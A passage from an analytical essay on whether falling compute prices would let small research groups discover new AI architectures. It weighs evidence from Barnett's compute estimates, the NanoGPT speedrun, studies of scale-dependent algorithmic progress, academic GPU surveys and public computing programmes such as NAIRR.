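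The trend probably overstates how quickly the necessary computation is growing. Barnett measured how much computation researchers used rather than how much they needed, and the groups with the fastest hardware tended to use the most operations. People with a large cluster will naturally run large experiments. He expects that researchers with less computing power would stop unpromising runs sooner, work at smaller scales, and perhaps turn to different kinds of ideas.

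Barnett's choice of models may also bias the trend. Seven of the eight ideas from 2024 came from the companies that made the two models, five from DeepSeek and two from Meta. A company can put its own new method into its next model within months, while an outsider's method usually has to wait for somebody to notice it. Some 2024 ideas that took little compute to discover may therefore be missing because they came too late for either model. He warns that developers prefer to cite their own work, though he applies this to the share of Chinese innovations and not to the growth rate.

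### Sutskever's cheap discoveries

In his November 2025 conversation with Patel, Sutskever argued that a discovery does not need the largest computers. He granted that the ideas of the 1990s were held back by a lack of computing power. But AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the current interest in neural networks, needed only two GPUs, he said. The transformer needed between 8 and 64, and he estimated that 64 GPUs from 2017 equal about two of today's. He added, less firmly, that one could argue the reasoning method behind OpenAI's o1 model did not use an especially large amount of computation either.

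Barnett's figures support his claim about the transformer. He counts only eight P100s, based on the transformer paper. Even 64 of them, at 10.6 TFLOP/s each, would have a lower combined peak than one H100.

Sutskever distinguishes proving that an idea works from building the best possible system with it. He agrees that much more computation helps in building the best system, especially when all the companies are following the same approach. He thinks a proof also requires some definite amount of computation, but that researchers now have enough. If the amount needed for a proof stays roughly constant, falling prices made it affordable years ago, and further price drops would do little for discovery. If it rises as models grow, researchers with small budgets will keep falling short. His examples don't show which is true, because he picked them for being famous successes and gave no figure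 for the most recent one.

Barnett lists four things missing from his own estimates, and each of them also weakens Sutskever's history.

The first is failed experiments. Published papers include only the runs that researchers chose to report, so Barnett calls his totals a lower bound on the compute they used. Suppose only one idea in twenty works and each failure uses as much compute as a success. One H100 would then take about 23 days to find something like the transformer, which is still a small amount of compute, and about 250 years to find something like multi-head latent attention.

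Second, every paper builds on earlier ones, whose computation Barnett does not include. This matters less for the access claim than it seems to, because a newcomer can read earlier papers without rerunning their experiments. But the transformer's 28 hours cover only the last step in its development.

The published evidence is also incomplete because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run some of the largest experiments and do not publish everything they learn. Outsiders therefore don't know whether these laboratories' unpublished discoveries took little computation. When Patel pointed out that OpenAI reportedly spends $5 to 6 billion a year on experiments, more than SSI has raised in total, Sutskever replied that larger companies divide their computation among many more projects. Even if that is true, each project could still have a lot of computation.

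The last gap is post-training, when developers teach a language model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Barnett notes that post-training has generally used much less computation than pretraining, so its discoveries may have needed less too, but he doubts that this will last. Sutskever told Patel, based on what people say on Twitter, that companies now seem to use more computation for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts, than for pretraining. Sutskever's o1 example belongs to post-training, and Barnett's data cannot confirm it.

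### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, offers more direct evidence because it fixes the hardware and lets the ideas vary. Contestants compete to write the program that trains a small language model fastest on eight H100 GPUs. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on text from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. At that loss, it gives the correct next token (a word or part of one) a geometric average probability of about 4%. The rules, as copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, forbid changes to the stream of text and require enough repeated runs to show that the result is not luck.

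METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 NanoGPT speedrun records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, the record training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. The final program used about eleven minutes of chip time and well under a hundredth of the operations used in the transformer paper. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a contestant's account of the 2025 records, the time stayed near three minutes for the first half of that year and then fell by a fifth, largely through improvements that nobody had published elsewhere.

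On 28 October 2026, Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, reported cutting the time further, from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds, by giving the model hints retrieved from short sequences of text. A larger model may already know most of what such hints contain, so the method may be less useful outside the contest than this speedup suggests. Öztürk, Pfefferle and Hutter (2026), in *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining*, started a similar contest for models that work with tables of data. On a single, less powerful GPU, the best program reaches the target in 0.92 minutes, 81 times faster than the original.

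The speedrun's best-known discovery is Muon, a new optimizer, meaning the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its numbers. An ordinary optimizer may change a few directions in a large matrix strongly and hardly touch the rest. Muon takes the proposed change $G$, which one can write as $USV^\top$ with the strength of each direction in $S$, and approximately replaces it with $UV^\top$, so that all directions get about the same strength. Computing this exactly would be too slow, so Muon scales $G$ down to a matrix $X$ and repeats a cheap step five times:

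$$X \leftarrow 3.4445\,X - 4.7750\,(XX^\top)X + 2.0315\,(XX^\top)^2X$$

Each repetition pushes the strengths towards a range between about 0.7 and 1.1. The contest's organisers say that a model trained with Muon learns about 1.5 times as much from each piece of text, for less than 2% more running time. Muon cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes in October 2024. It was discovered on one machine, but it mattered to the frontier because companies later used it to train two large models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

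Muon also drew on earlier work that the eight H100s do not account for. Its inventors had worked out many of the details in an earlier contest on tiny images, and the central calculation goes back to a theoretical paper by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, who sent them a draft. METR classified Muon as the only idea among the first 20 records that originated in the speedrun. Over the whole period, methods imported from elsewhere made training 6.7 times faster, adapted methods 3.0 times and invented methods 1.6 times, which multiply to about 31. About a third of the later records contained an invention, so the contest has become more original as contestants used up the published methods.

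Architecture accounts for a fair share of the early gains. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists records, the first ten of which make training 5.8 times faster, and the changes under "Architecture" multiply to a factor of about 2.1. Some of what contestants found also helps larger models. In a note quoted by Willison (2026), Andrej Karpathy, who wrote the original nanoGPT, said he can now match GPT-2 for about $73, compared with $43,000 in 2019. He said many of his latest improvements came from the speedrun. The organisers concede that other tricks in their programs are unlikely to work at large scale.

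All of these architectural changes modify a transformer, and the contest makes it hard for them to do anything else. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes an attempt by three Yale students. They tried a couple of dozen ideas from recent papers and from conversations with AI models, and nearly all made training slower or the model worse. The one that worked removes the part of attention's output that only repeats information the model already has about the current word. With the strength of the removal fixed, the model narrowly missed the target. When they let the model learn the strength separately in each place, which added 36 parameters, training could stop 30 steps earlier, and the record fell by 0.6 seconds to 81.2 seconds.

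They concluded that an addition only has to improve on the model without it, while a replacement has to outperform a component that experts have been tuning for months. A wholly new architecture would have to replace nearly everything at once and would start out untuned, so it could lose badly to the transformer even if it were the better design. The speedrun is therefore good evidence that eight GPUs are enough to find useful improvements, but it gives little evidence about whether they are enough to find the transformer's successor.

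Finding the short winning runs also took a great deal of searching. If the students had put each of their two dozen ideas through their full routine of one trial run and eight repeats, the training alone would have taken just under 40 chip-hours, which is within reach of a university class. Searching by machine may take far more computation. *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, a comparison by the AI company Prime Intellect, covers 153 runs in which 18 AI models worked by themselves on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. The most successful model cut the number of steps to 3,010 after one day and to 2,726 after 8.7 days of work. If it kept eight H100s busy throughout, at the speed assumed above, it used about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 60 times as much as all the experiments in the transformer paper.

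## Whether results from small experiments hold at large scale

Suppose a new architecture is no more efficient than the old one at 10¹⁷ FLOP, but its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in scale. It would be 4 times as efficient at 10¹⁹ FLOP and 256 times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. A small group that tests all its ideas at 10¹⁷ FLOP would see no benefit and discard this one along with the useless ones.

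At $2 an hour for a chip running at a quarter of its peak speed, 10¹⁷ FLOP costs about 22 cents, 10¹⁹ FLOP costs $22, and 10²⁵ FLOP costs $22 million. The group could therefore have caught its mistake for $22. But if the advantage only appeared above 10²³ FLOP, a single run at that scale would cost over $200,000, and a fair comparison takes several runs. The cost of proving an improvement depends on the scale at which it becomes visible and on whether smaller runs show any sign of it.

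An improvement is scale-invariant if it saves the same fraction of computation at every size, and scale-dependent if its benefit grows with the amount of computation. A small experiment is enough to find a scale-invariant improvement. Muon, the optimizer from the NanoGPT speedrun, seems to be close to scale-invariant, which may be why it was still useful in much larger models.

### Which improvements grew with scale

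Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods had made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this gain to particular inventions. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced single components with older versions, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss.

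| Newer component | Older component | Saving in computation |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU (a formula for each artificial neuron's output) | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| RMSNorm before each layer | RMSNorm after each layer | 1.87× |
| RMSNorm before each layer | LayerNorm before each layer | 1.09× |
| Cosine schedule for the size of training steps | Earlier schedules | under 1.05× |
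| AdamW optimizer | SGD optimizer | 1.67× |

Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" transformer with four older components. Multiplying the savings measured for each component separately predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They suspect that old parts work better with other old parts. They also noticed that papers proposing a method usually report larger gains than later papers that use it only for comparison. A method that saves 40% on a small group's test model may therefore save much less in a system that already has other improvements.

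Next they compared how whole architectures respond to scale. They trained modern and Retro transformers of up to 29 million parameters, as well as LSTMs, the leading type of language model before the transformer. To each architecture they fitted a curve relating the loss $L$ to the computation $C$:

$$L = 1.9 + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

The 1.9 represents the part of the text that no model can predict. The exponent $\alpha$ determines how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks, and it was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the Retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. If an old and a new method both follow such curves, setting their losses equal shows that the saving in computation grows in proportion to $C^{\,1-\alpha_{\text{old}}/\alpha_{\text{new}}}$. The saving from replacing the LSTM with the modern transformer grows by a factor of about 1.9 for every tenfold increase in computation, close to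 the doubling in the invented example. The saving from replacing the Retro transformer grows by only about 10%.

The second finding that changed with scale is a rule for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised that a developer with ten times the computation should use a model about 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that a more even split worked better, and named the resulting model Chinchilla.

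Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated both changes to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a large training run in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTM to transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule by 3.7, and the scale-invariant improvements together by 2.6. The combined factor is about 3,360 (6,930 in the paper's first version). Because the gains multiply, they measured each share in logarithms, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. The earlier estimate is 6.5 times as large as theirs. They suggest that better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or many small inventions could explain the difference.

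These results mean that the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the model chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever-larger transformers that all use mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each word. Compared with LSTMs of the same budget, the series becomes 63% more efficient every year. Compared with ordinary transformers, it is always exactly twice as efficient, so there is no progress. Both measurements are correct, but the apparent progress in the first comes from making an existing design larger.

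### Growing computation as a source of algorithmic progress

If most of the gain came from changes that needed scale, some of the progress that researchers credited to better methods was due to larger budgets. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) tries to separate the two effects using projections by Gundlach and colleagues. With the actual growth in budgets, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025. If training had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, and nearly all of that would have come from replacing the LSTM.

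Small developers therefore gained much less from new methods than large ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have produced only a 20-fold gain, while a decade of hardware improvement at the pace of Moore's law (a doubling every two years) produces a 32-fold gain. They infer that a limit on computation would slow the discovery of new methods as well as their use, since nobody would see what a scale-dependent method can do. Forethought adds that such methods are easier to notice at large scale. With today's computing budgets, even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM, so its inventor would need less skill at tuning.

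This partly supports the access claim. If the price of computing falls a thousandfold, a group with a fixed budget can run experiments at a thousand times the scale. At that scale, a method whose advantage grows like the transformer's would show about seven times the saving it showed before. Newcomers would then be able to see the benefits of some methods that had looked useless. However, large companies have been running experiments of that size for years and may already have found these methods.

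Gundlach and colleagues' inference relies on extrapolating by a factor of roughly 65,000, because the largest transformer in their study took only about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. When they made the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Scale-dependent changes still made up most of the total, but its size is very uncertain.

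They also warn that somebody may find "golden" settings that make the older methods look better. People long considered SGD much worse than newer optimizers for transformers, until one study nearly closed the gap by choosing the right settings. LSTMs have had far less tuning at scale than transformers. Earlier comparisons of exponents are mixed. One found little difference between transformers and LSTM hybrids in machine translation, while another found transformers improve faster with scale in speech models.

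The 88% estimate of the scale-dependent share could also be too low. Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture-of-experts as a fixed twofold saving, but Forethought cites later estimates of 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, both growing with scale. These estimates are badly inconsistent, since the higher one is for the smaller compute budget, but if either is roughly right, the scale-dependent share is above 88%.

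Nobody seems to have tested directly on frontier models whether results from small experiments hold at large scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models a system's capability as $k \log F + b$, where $F$ is its training computation. The paper's main estimate of progress assumes that better methods raise $b$, which helps equally at every scale, whereas a scale-dependent method would raise $k$. Distinguishing the two requires frontier-quality models trained at very different scales, and the data contained too few. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says only that much of the measured gain "might" come from a handful of scale-dependent changes.

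*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large scales but suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large budgets because budgets were growing. With fixed budgets, they would have had no reason to look for such methods and no way to confirm them, and might instead have tried to get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. If so, the record reflects which methods researchers looked for rather than which ones exist, and a limit on computation would redirect discovery more than stop it. Groups with little money may therefore be able to find good methods for small budgets that larger companies have had no reason to seek.

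### One large experiment or many small ones

In June 2017, when transformers were new, Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, wrote in an email to Elon Musk and others that a laboratory can use computation to run one big experiment quickly or many experiments in parallel. He credited 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly and considered parallel ones much less useful. OpenAI (2024) published the email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*.

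He explained that a large cluster could once run more experiments but could not run a single large one quickly. Google's only advantage over an academic laboratory was therefore the number of experiments it could run, which he considered a minor advantage. Then several groups worked out how to combine hundreds of GPUs, so an experiment 100 times as large could run in about the same time. He estimated that the cluster a laboratory needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger.

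A month later he wrote that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that take 7 to 10 days to train. He attributed this to human psychology, saying that researchers struggle to keep everything in their heads and improve on an experiment when it takes longer, and use a bigger model when it takes less time. If he is right, faster hardware tends to make experiments larger instead of shorter, and a group that keeps its experiments at the old size falls behind.

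The 95% figure is Sutskever's impression, and he had a reason to favor it, because the same email asked for ten times as many GPUs. The transformer, which appeared that month, is a strong counterexample because its experiments were small. But if he was roughly right, the access claim is much weaker. A hundred newcomers with small computers would run many experiments in parallel, and he thought that use of computing power contributed little. Cheaper computation would help mainly by letting each of them run something bigger.

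In 2025, Patel asked Sutskever how SSI would pick the next transformer out of 50 ideas. Sutskever said that someone doing something different does not need "the absolute maximal scale" to prove it.

This is plausible for SSI. It could spend $1 million on each of 50 ideas with less than 2% of the $3 billion it has raised, and each idea would get about 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At that scale, the new architecture in the invented example would show a saving of about 100-fold, which would be easy to detect. His two statements can also both be true, because an experiment may need to be large without being the largest in the world.

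A group with a few thousand dollars would have to test all 50 ideas in small, cheap runs and spend the rest of its money on the best few. This works only if the small runs rank the ideas in roughly the right order.

### Predicting large runs from small ones

A group can learn more by testing an idea at several sizes than at one, because it can then see a trend. In the invented example, runs at three sizes would show that the new architecture needs twice as much computation as the old one at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same amount at 10¹⁷, and half as much at 10¹⁸. A curve fitted to such results is called a scaling law, and a group can use it to identify a promising method before the method has any advantage. The final experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, for example, took three days on eight V100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2017, and were enough to show that transformers improve faster with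 scale than LSTMs.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) gives three reasons to rely on small experiments. First, if the training data stay the same, a model's capabilities depend only on its loss, so loss is a sufficient measure. Second, with careful tuning, scaling laws hold even for tiny models. Third, larger models are much less sensitive to their hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training, so the final scale-up is the easy part. The paper recommends tuning and comparing options at small scale, then scaling up the best one. If the results don't follow the expected curve, the cause is probably a problem with the settings, the model or the program. The paper concedes that extrapolation has statistical limits and that small errors can compound.

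Tuning is necessary because a good architecture with bad settings can perform worse than a weaker one. Tuning a large model by trial and error takes too much computing power, so researchers find the best settings on small models and transfer them to large ones. One such setting is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of eleven model sizes, using only 5% of the usual training text per trial. They then fitted a line through the best rates and used it to set the rate for every model in the main experiment.

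Kaplan's rule shows how an extrapolated scaling law can fail. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula that assumes Chinchilla's law is correct. By that formula, the two rules perform almost equally at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but following Kaplan's rule wastes nearly three quarters of the computation at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about 98% at 10²⁵ FLOP. A direct comparison at 10¹⁹ FLOP would therefore not have revealed the problem at larger scales.

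The transformer's advantage was easier to recognise in small tests. Forethought reports that its compute saving over the LSTM was already about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28-fold at 10¹⁷. Small tests therefore revealed the largest improvement of the period, though they greatly understated its size. Scale-dependence may be a bigger problem for adjustments to an existing method than for a really good new architecture. But one case cannot establish this, and an architecture discarded after a small test would not be in anybody's records.

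When data is limited, a result from a small model can also reverse in a larger one. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examines how many times a model should reread a limited supply of text. On text derived from Wikipedia, 36 repetitions gave a lower loss than 24 for a model with 35 million parameters. For a model with 80 million, little more than twice the size, 24 gave the lower loss, by a margin equivalent to giving the correct token about 15% more probability. Measuring the smaller model more precisely wouldn't have predicted this reversal, because its results don't determine how the comparison changes with size.

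Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined published training methods and public text collections from various years between 2019 and 2025, at budgets of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At the top budget, they credited better data with a 12-fold saving in compute and better model designs with a 3.7-fold saving. They caution that both figures might be different at larger scales. Small models can absorb little, so they benefit from carefully chosen text, while large models may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought cites a paper with a similar finding, that filtering the data helps at small budgets but is best left out at large ones. A small group can therefore also mistakenly spend its money promoting a method that stops working at scale.

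In the same experiments, the method behind the NeoX model beat GPT-2's at every budget up to 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP but lost to it at 10¹⁹. This could be another reversal, but Patel and Han suspect noise in the test questions, since NeoX still had the lower loss on one collection of text. They had fitted NeoX's learning rates to trials at a few sizes, and they say that limited tuning makes their results for model designs less certain than the error bars indicate. With so few runs, it is hard to tell a real change in ranking from chance or poor settings.

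Researchers also disagree about whether loss is the right measure to extrapolate. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) argues that loss is a poor measure of some skills, such as finding one fact in a text and using it to find a second. Nearly every model in its tests guessed at random on the simplest task of this kind, so the scores could not show which architecture would learn it best. It concludes that researchers who compare architectures by loss may pick the wrong one for reasoning, which conflicts with the first principle of *Small-Scale Experiments*. It proposes training models on artificial examples of the skill and testing them on new ones. This makes differences in how easily architectures learn the skill measurable in models with fewer than 100 million parameters.

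Testing architectures on artificial puzzles would suit small groups well, since the models wouldn't need to be large enough to pick up the skill from ordinary web text. But somebody has to decide in advance which skills matter and write examples of them, and an architecture that learns the puzzles quickly may still be worse at everything else.

Reinforcement learning may be the hardest technique to study in small experiments. A model has to solve a problem at least occasionally before training can reward the attempt, and Forethought notes that small models level off at much lower performance than large ones. It considers the technique likely to be scale-dependent but finds no conclusive evidence. A small group can avoid part of this problem by starting with an open model that a company has already trained. The group can then test new ways of teaching that model to reason, but testing a new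 architecture would usually require it to pay for its own pretraining.

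## Whether cheaper computation would bring in more groups and more varied architectures

When the price of an experiment falls, the only groups that can newly afford it are those whose budgets were slightly too small before. If every group had either $100 or $100 million to spend, cutting the price from $1 million to $500,000 would bring in nobody. The number of new groups depends on how budgets are distributed among groups and on whether the experiment stays the same size as computation gets cheaper.

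### A toy model of access

Suppose, as an invented example, that the number of groups able to spend at least $x$ dollars on one experiment is

$$N(x) = C\,x^{-a}$$

where $C$ is a constant. The exponent $a$ determines how quickly the number of groups grows towards smaller budgets. If $a = 1$, ten times as many groups can pay for a $100,000 experiment as for a $1 million one. If $a = 0.5$, only about three times as many can.

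Now let the price of computation fall by a factor of $k$ while the experiment grows by a factor of $g$. The number of groups that can afford the experiment then changes by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{k}{g}\right)^{a}$$

If computation becomes a thousand times cheaper and the experiment stays the same size, 1,000 times as many groups can afford it at $a = 1$, and about 32 times as many at $a = 0.5$. If the experiment also grows a hundredfold, those factors fall to 10 and about 3. If it grows a thousandfold, no more groups can afford it than before, whatever the value of $a$.

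Nobody seems to have measured $a$ for AI research, but some published figures allow a crude guess. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers about 5,900 papers on foundation models, which are large models that other people can adapt to their own tasks. Eight leading conferences accepted these papers between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs and the average paper 46, so a few papers must have used enormous numbers. If GPU counts followed the curve in the toy model, this gap between median and average would put $a$ at about 1.05.

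This guess is unreliable because only about one paper in six gave a GPU count, one or two giant projects can greatly shift the average, and GPU counts don't measure budgets. Still, it suggests that the generous case, with $a$ near 1, is not absurd.

The curve also has to flatten out at some point, because once everyone with the necessary skills can afford an experiment, making it cheaper brings in nobody else. The papers that Hao and colleagues collected came from 611 academic institutions and 163 companies. A thousand times as many would be over 700,000, far more universities and AI companies than the world has.

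### Experiments that grow faster than prices fall

We can apply the model to Barnett's estimates that the computation used in experiments grows 2.53-fold a year and computation per dollar grows about 1.3-fold. If both are right, the cost of a typical experiment nearly doubles each year (2.53 / 1.3 ≈ 1.95) and rises about 28-fold in five years. Experiments would grow a thousandfold in seven and a half years, long before prices fell by the same factor.

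The growth rate is uncertain, and over five years the uncertainty adds up. The table shows how many of 100 groups could still afford a typical experiment if their budgets stayed the same:

| Growth of experiments per year | Cost after five years | Groups left at $a = 1$ | Groups left at $a = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.86-fold (low end of Barnett's range) | 6 times | 17 | 41 |
| 2.53-fold (central estimate) | 28 times | 4 | 19 |
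| 3.38-fold (high end) | 119 times | 1 | 9 |

Budgets do grow, but not nearly enough to make up for this. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that median spending on all research, not only computation, rose about 50% between 2020 and 2025 at US university computing departments that award doctorates, before adjusting for inflation. Over the most recent year, spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending in the poorest quarter of departments barely grew.

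On these numbers, falling prices slow the rate at which groups drop out of the experiments behind leading models, but do not widen access to them.

However, as Barnett acknowledges, researchers could manage with less. Training Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, originally took three days on 64 GPUs, or 192 GPU-days. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) estimated how long the same training would take on four A100s, an Nvidia chip that many universities own, by timing a few training steps and multiplying. With default settings it would take 41 days. They then searched through combinations of known techniques for saving time and memory, none of which changes the training recipe, and got the estimate down to 18 days, or 72 GPU-days. That is 2.7 times fewer GPU-days than the original training, a saving that would offset about a year and a half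 of rising costs at Barnett's rates, though a group can make it only once.

The typical paper does not seem to follow Barnett's trend. Hao and colleagues found that most projects used one to eight GPUs throughout 2022–2024. Since chips keep getting faster, the same number of GPUs performs more operations each year at roughly the same cost. Ordinary research on foundation models has therefore stayed about as affordable, while the experiments behind methods later used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 became much larger.

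This gap has two possible explanations. Companies with large clusters may run large experiments simply because they can, in which case outsiders have lost little. Or the methods still worth finding may need large experiments, in which case most affordable research is done at too small a scale to find them. The evidence on scale-dependent methods somewhat supports the second explanation, but Barnett's 36 ideas don't show which is correct.

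### What academic researchers can use

Allen and Taufer, writing for the Computing Community Consortium, a US organisation of computing researchers, report that a typical academic AI researcher can use about four GPUs at a time and that 85% have no budget for renting computers in the cloud. Their article dates from November 2026, but these figures come from Khandelwal and colleagues, who surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. The sample was small and informal. About 60% of respondents were doctoral students, and the survey spread by word of mouth, Twitter and academic chat groups. Hao and colleagues also found a median of four GPUs in a much larger set of papers, which makes the survey's figure of four GPUs more believable.

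The lack of cloud budgets suggests that small groups can't always rent the hardware they can't buy. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that universities prefer to own hardware because owning it costs less over its lifetime. A machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy, but about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years.

Researchers may have to wait to use a machine even when their institution owns it. One respondent waited up to two or three days for GPUs, and another said waits were much longer before conference deadlines. At 41% of respondents' institutions, a job could not run on more than one machine at once, which limits both model size and training speed. Two thirds of respondents rated their satisfaction with their computing clusters at three out of five or lower.

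Only 17% said they pretrained language models or similar systems with fewer than a billion parameters. Most used their GPUs to run or adapt existing models, or to train small ones.

More of them could pretrain if they were willing to wait. Khandelwal and colleagues compared what different machines would cost and how long each would take to train Pythia-1B:

| Machine | Approximate price | Days to train Pythia-1B |
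|---|---|---|
| Two RTX 3090s (a chip for desktop computers) | $4,000 | 108 |
| Two H100s | $60,000 | 16 |
| Four A100s | $85,000 | 18 |
| Four H100s | $130,000 | 8 |

A group with $4,000 can therefore do the same training run as a group with $130,000. But the median project in the survey by Hao and colleagues lasted 123 days. In that time the richer group can finish fifteen runs, while the poorer group can finish only one, which leaves no time to fix a mistake or do a second run for comparison. Since most new ideas fail, the number of attempts a group can make matters more than whether it can make one at all.

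For larger models, accepting a longer training time is not a practical substitute for better hardware. A Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters would take 32 days to train on eight H100s and nearly 20 years on two RTX 3090s.

These differences have grown over time. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) examined 650 notable machine learning systems. Among those in the top quarter for computation in their time, the share made by academic laboratories fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. In 2021 papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, teams with industry members reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams did. Allen and Taufer add that industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024 and that Epoch AI found none from academia.

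Computation got much cheaper during those years, so this history is evidence against the access claim. It does not refute the claim, because the number of university experiments can rise even as universities' share falls. Besiroglu and colleagues also point out that universities lack staff as well as chips. Running a large cluster takes dedicated engineers, whereas a doctoral student in machine learning usually works alone or in a small team.

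### Public computing programmes

Governments can widen access without waiting for prices to fall. The main US effort for AI is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers computing time, data and models from public agencies and companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. A pilot began in January 2024. By Allen and Taufer's count, it supported about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states in its first two and a half years.

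In September 2026 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a NAIRR Operations Center under the San Diego Supercomputer Center, with $35 million in funding. The centre will run the website that gives researchers access, coordinate the organisations that supply computing time, and train users. According to Government Executive (2026), the pilot was due to expire in January 2026 and is now becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure. It still has no permanent basis in law. MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* reports that senators from both parties reintroduced a bill in 2026 that would provide one.

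A second programme offers $100 million for up to ten regional hubs, because NSF says access to AI infrastructure "remains highly uneven across the nation". NSF's money will pay for coordination, staff development and training, and the regional partners are to pool the hardware. Together the two awards come to less than 3% of what Denain and Wu estimate OpenAI spent on computation for research and development in 2024, and neither is mainly for chips.

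It is also unclear how many designers of new learning systems these programmes will reach. NSF describes the hubs as a way to speed up scientific discovery with AI, so many users will probably be biologists or physicists who apply existing models. Researchers without their own machines don't automatically get time on shared ones. Between 2014 and 2023, R1 universities, the most research-intensive category in the United States, accounted for about 71% of users and three quarters of computing time on the national systems that existed before NAIRR.

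Public provision can be far more generous than this. A survey respondent said that Swiss universities would soon share a cluster under the Swiss AI initiative, and Khandelwal and colleagues, who ran the survey, confirmed that it would have 10,000 H100s. At the machine prices in the table above, the chips would cost over $300 million. Ten Swiss groups could each have the 1,000 H100s that Barnett projects for a typical new method in 2028. By contrast, a respondent from Oman said that it was hard to find GPUs anywhere in the Middle East. A professor at a US liberal arts college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four RTX 3090s.

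Besiroglu and colleagues mention several other public efforts. The UK has been setting up an AI Research Resource. In France, the public computing organisation GENCI helped support BigScience, an open research project that ran in 2021 and 2022. China's government sponsors laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, with funding and computation that Besiroglu and colleagues call unrivalled. Chinese research organisations produced a notable share of the large models made outside industry, which suggests that a country can decide how wide its compute divide becomes.

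### Borrowing a trained model

The cheapest way to take part in AI research is to start with a model that someone else has paid to pretrain. Companies such as Meta publish the weights (the trained numbers) of some models for anyone to modify. Hao and colleagues found that researchers used Meta's open-weight Llama models more than any others. Researchers had earlier taken up BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Besiroglu and colleagues report that the number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT and its relatives more than tripled from 2019 to 2021.

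Open weights have probably done more for access than any recent fall in chip prices, since they let groups download models that cost millions of dollars to pretrain. They do much less to help groups discover new architectures. A group that starts from Llama inherits its architecture and can change only what happens after pretraining, or make limited modifications to the existing design.

Of the papers Hao and colleagues collected, 47% mainly proposed new methods, a category that includes architectures and ways of training. Only 13% dealt with pretraining, while 49% dealt with running finished models and 36% with adapting them. A new architecture usually has to go through pretraining to be tested properly, so at most about one paper in seven can have done this.

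That is still roughly 800 papers in three years, so attempts are not scarce. The pretraining papers reported significantly more GPUs than the rest, so cheaper computation might well lead to more pretraining papers. It is harder to say whether it would make them more varied.

Besiroglu and colleagues worry that open models may make research less varied. A popular model can become the standard for architectures and for input and output formats, and so keep rival standards from developing. A company that releases a model also steers outside researchers towards the questions it cares about. If most newcomers start with the same few models, the field becomes more uniform as it grows.

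### How many more ideas more groups would bring

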